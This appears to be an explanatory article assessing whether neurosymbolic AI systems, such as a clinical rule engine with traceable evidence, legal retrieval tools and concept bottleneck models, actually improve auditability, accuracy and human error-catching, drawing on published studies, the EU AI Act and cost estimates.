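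The checks behind these perfect scores were easy to pass. For the facts and the report, a program checked only that the fields were not empty, so a trace with the wrong diagnosis would have passed. The steps can also be incomplete, since some list at most eight pieces of evidence and one kind omits a condition that the engine tested. Das and colleagues conclude that their results establish "structural auditability" and that clinical correctness and usefulness need separate evaluation.

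The one imperfect score reflects 12,117 rows (0.71%) in which one part of the output recorded an observation as present while another recorded it as missing. Five combinations of a feature and a dataset account for all of these rows, so the cause was a repeated clash of definitions rather than random corruption. The rules rely on the entry that marks an observation as present. If that entry is wrong, the engine may fail to recommend a test the patient needs. Das and colleagues point out that only the original patient records could rule this out.

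Das and colleagues also tested how much the distinction between incomplete and missing evidence matters. In 90 traces from 30 patients, they made the engine treat some of its available evidence as missing, including any that was only partly recorded. The recommendations changed in 20 traces. In ten dengue traces, the engine recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review. They replayed the rules and found that all ten changes came from one sign, haemoconcentration, a rise in the concentration of red blood cells that can warn of severe dengue.

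An engineer could trace a dangerous change in advice back to a single premise, which would be very hard with a plain language model. But the researchers had caused the change themselves, so they knew there was something to look for. They also planted the faults in their test of a program that checks traces. The program caught all 450, which included empty premises and source files that didn't exist, and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. It does not check whether a source supports the fact attributed to it, the kind of fault a pharmacist would most need to know about.

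Records have also helped researchers find a mistake they had not planted in a trace. Hospitals sometimes backdate a diagnosis to before it was available to staff. A model tested on such records appears to predict illnesses that its input already reveals. *EHR2Trace* (2026) describes software that links each event in a model's input to the original record and the rules that converted it. This let researchers measure how much backdated diagnoses had inflated a model's scores. But they were developers investigating a dataset, with far more time than someone checking one patient's prescription.

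*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) proposes storing each refusal to answer with its reason, so that a reader can tell a withheld answer from a missing value. This would help with the empty fields that cause problems for the warfarin rule. The experiment used synthetic data, and the paper makes no claim about performance on real clinical records.

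### What the law requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The Act also entitles people significantly affected by certain decisions to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The logging duty does not require a proof or a source for every claim, so a log of a language model's inputs and outputs might satisfy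 it without a symbolic trace. Such a trace could form part of the log, but the operator would also have to record malfunctions and changes to the system. The trace would also help explain a decision, although it can't show how much weight a doctor or official gave to the system's advice.

### Whether the answers are more accurate

The best-known independent test of commercial retrieval tools dates from spring 2024, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to three research products and to GPT-4, then a leading general model. They registered the questions in advance and marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave no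 citation for a true claim. On a sample of 48 answers, a separate marker agreed with the original marks 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the full set of questions, partly because they answered less. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, as did more than two-fifths of those from each of the other two. Magesh and colleagues found that when those two tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

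Both companies have claimed lower hallucination rates for their own products than the study found. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which makes the Westlaw and Practical Law tools, had said that retrieval in the Westlaw product "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". After the study came out, a LexisNexis executive said that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*.

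Critics more fairly complained that the first version of the study compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its publisher's in-house lawyers (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The researchers then added Westlaw's general research tool, which was more accurate than Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

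Many of the errors would have been hard to spot from the citation alone. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case in which the state's highest court had struck that law down. A lawyer who clicked the link and searched for the law would have found it discussed there, but would have discovered the mistake only by reading on to the decision.

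The study can't show whether symbolic structure improves accuracy. GPT-4 answered without access to the legal databases, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having the right documents from the effects of other differences between the products. All three products fetch text for a language model, and the study did not test explicit rules or a knowledge graph separately. To isolate the effect of symbolic structure, researchers would have to give one model the same facts twice, once as ordinary sentences and once as a graph, and compare the answers.

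The newer experiments described earlier leave the same gap. Canedo's models answered much better when the prompt included relevant triples, but the same facts written as sentences might have helped as much. In the system that Ahmad and Khan studied, the graph provided a record but did not measurably improve accuracy.

### Testing people with citations and code

If the main contribution is the record, its value depends on what people do with it. A reader might doubt the advice about ibuprofen, never check it and follow it anyway, so it helps to distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes this distinction in a table of user studies. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

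Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and attaches the steps of the calculation to each number it reports. It reports, for example, that 31.3% of South African mobile visitors abandon their carts before checkout. A reader who points at the figure learns that 67.3% of these visitors put something in the cart, 36% reached checkout, and the chatbot subtracted the second number from the first. The figure is therefore a share of all South African mobile visitors, and the share among those who had put something in the cart is about 46.5%. A manager who had misunderstood the figure could correct the mistake without reading code.

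The researchers tested these citations in two online experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. In each experiment, 30 people saw citations with the steps, 30 saw the program code and its output, and 30 saw no explanation. Everyone rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate).

In the first experiment, the average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. Every statement was correct, so these ratings don't show whether people checked the evidence or just felt reassured by seeing some.

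In the second experiment, four statements were wrong. Two misreported a correct calculation, and two came from a calculation that was missing a step, such as selecting only customers aged 45 to 70. The last column below is the average rating of correct statements minus that of wrong ones, a rough measure of how well people told them apart.

| Explanation | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
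|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Steps, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The results with citations look far better, but for that group only, the interface marked each wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, so people had to believe a correct warning rather than find an error. An accurate checker is useful, but a system that knows which claims are wrong could also correct them before anyone reads them. The main danger is an error the checker misses, because the interface marks claims that pass in blue. The checker caught every wrong statement in the experiment, so the experiment did not test whether the blue marking would make people more likely to accept a wrong claim.

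The code group provides better evidence that people can use a trace. Nobody had marked the errors for them, and more than half had little or no coding experience, but they rated wrong statements much lower than the group with no explanation did. Their average rating for wrong statements was almost exactly neutral, though, so they probably missed many errors. Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions. They also report only an average time for each experiment, a little under 25 minutes, and not times by group, so it isn't clear how much work the explanations added.

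Law and colleagues also describe earlier research by Kim and colleagues on factual questions. Clickable sources made people more willing to rely on correct answers and less willing to rely on wrong ones, especially when the interface highlighted inconsistencies. That is encouraging, but the highlighting may again have shown readers some problems they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

### Testing people who can correct a concept

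Concept bottleneck models test the hybrid idea more directly, because a person can change a symbol and see the model's new answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people sorted ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent. The model had classified eight of the ten correctly. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's classification, some also saw six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and some could change those concepts.

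People working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing only the verdict raised this to 81%, and both versions with concepts raised it to 83%. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant. Being able to change the concepts did not improve the overall score.

When the model got an email wrong, participants who saw only its verdict gave the right answer, overruling the model, 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts. Each participant had two such emails, so the concepts led to about one extra caught error for every four people. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the experiment directly measured how often people caught errors.

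In the other study, 342 participants told apart two species of sparrow. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that people who used the models, especially those who could change the concepts, could do better than people who worked unaided or saw only a verdict. The benefit appeared only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively used the controls. That last condition is hard to interpret, because people who choose to use the controls may also be more careful. The researchers also removed participants who failed attention checks or kept leaving the page, which cut the sparrow sample from 551 to 342. The results may therefore not carry over to a workplace such as a hospital, where distracted staff would still be using the system.

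Hybrid systems don't necessarily help experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 dermatology specialists and trainees ten pictures each, with a model that was right about seven of them. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Explanations and corrections brought people's choices closer to the models' but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Corrections often increased people's trust in a model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

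Most corrections also did not change the model's recommendation. The dermatologists changed concepts 93 times, and the model's diagnosis changed only 14 times. In blackjack, 29 of 243 changes altered the suggested move. Some participants were only exploring, and they can learn something about the model from a change that has no effect. But a doctor who corrects a concept and sees the same diagnosis may reasonably conclude that the correction did not matter, even when the model is giving the wrong concept too much weight.

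The dermatology study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its 12 participants made only 36 judgements on pictures the model had got wrong. It also had no comparison group without the concepts, because every participant could see and change them. Researchers would need about 216 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one in the email study, from 55% to 68%. With three wrong answers per doctor, that is 72 doctors per group.

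More generally, we can't assume that a person with a readable system will do well. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI was better than the person. Reviewing a drug interaction system is a decision task, and the AI may well be more accurate than the reviewer on routine cases. If so, a reviewer who overrules it too often would make the advice worse.

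Controlled studies of this kind are scarce. Bogani and colleagues call the evidence on concept-based explanations very limited, and Scaraggi and colleagues describe collaboration built on neurosymbolic AI as underexplored. None of the experiments described here gave people a rule engine's trace or a proof. Das and colleagues produced tens of thousands of such traces but did not evaluate clinicians' decisions. Any conclusion about the pharmacist's case is therefore extrapolated from experiments that used emails, sparrows and shopping data.

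### What the reviews count

Reviews of hybrid systems often present better interpretability as an established benefit. Rani and colleagues searched for work that combines language models with symbolic methods and included 177 studies, but a study could be counted without measuring whether anyone understood an answer better. They recorded how each system connects its parts, what it is for and which "transparency aspects" it has. A system that displays a path through a graph could be recorded as having such an aspect even if nobody had used the path to find an error.

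The review's selection rules also limit what we can infer from its total. One rule admits papers "demonstrating enhancements in explainability, reasoning, or interpretability through symbolic AI". That suits a catalogue of promising methods, but we can't estimate how often symbolic methods fail to improve anything from papers selected partly for reporting improvements. A paper could also qualify by improving reasoning alone, without making a system easier to explain or interpret.

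Other surveys have the same gap. Davis, Sadiq and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Vision-Language Models*, state that neural-symbolic systems give more interpretable explanations. They then sort systems by when an outside source enters the process, whether it supplies facts or computation, and how developers connect it. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, also list explainability as an attraction of hybrid systems, but they compare frameworks by their logical languages, neural models and methods of combining the two, not by interpretability.

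A rule engine's trace contains information that a bare answer does not, so none of this means that the systems are hard to interpret. The reviews show that many developers have built ways to display this information. Establishing whether it helps people requires experiments like those of Bogani and colleagues.

### What the record costs

Somebody has to write and maintain the symbolic part, even when it is tiny compared with Cyc. Das and colleagues' engine covers three diseases, with seven links between missing evidence and a recommended test. Adding a fourth disease would require new medical knowledge, new links and another clinical review. Even for one disease, the rules for choosing a test can be complicated. Dengue antigen and genetic tests are useful in the first seven days of symptoms, while an antibody test is the main one after that, so a good rule also has to depend on when the symptoms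 began.

A narrower store leaves more questions unanswered. Magesh and colleagues attribute Practical Law AI's 62% rate of incomplete answers to its limited set of documents. For a pharmacist, "no record" is better than invented advice, but someone still has to find the answer for the patient.

Making a model readable can also remove information it needs. Bogani and colleagues restricted their models to six concepts to avoid overloading participants. In the dermatology study, Furby and colleagues kept only the 22 of 48 clinical signs that appeared at least 50 times in the data. A doctor who noticed one of the other 26 could not enter it. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task, and measuring the loss would require comparing the restricted model with an unrestricted one trained on the same data.

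Symbolic reasoning can also be slow. In the 30-patient test, Das and colleagues' engine took between 15 and 85 seconds per patient on average, depending on the dataset. Much of that time may have been spent opening and searching spreadsheets, which better software could avoid. Other delays come from the reasoning itself. According to Sinha and colleagues, DeepProbLog has to search exhaustively, whereas a newer framework called Scallop can save time by keeping only the highest-ranked results. An auditor who wants every derivation of an answer would then lose some of them.

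The biggest drawback of traces may be the time they take to read. Magesh and colleagues note that longer legal answers take substantially more time to check, because a lawyer has to verify each statement and citation. Suppose a hospital's system gives 300 pieces of advice a day, 2% of them wrong, and a pharmacist takes 20 seconds to read each trace. Reading them all would take 100 minutes a day. If traces raised the share of errors caught from 55% to 68%, as the concepts did for emails, the pharmacists would catch about 0.8 more errors a day. The hospital could reduce the reading time by requiring pharmacists to read traces only for drugs such as warfarin, where a missed error can cause serious bleeding.
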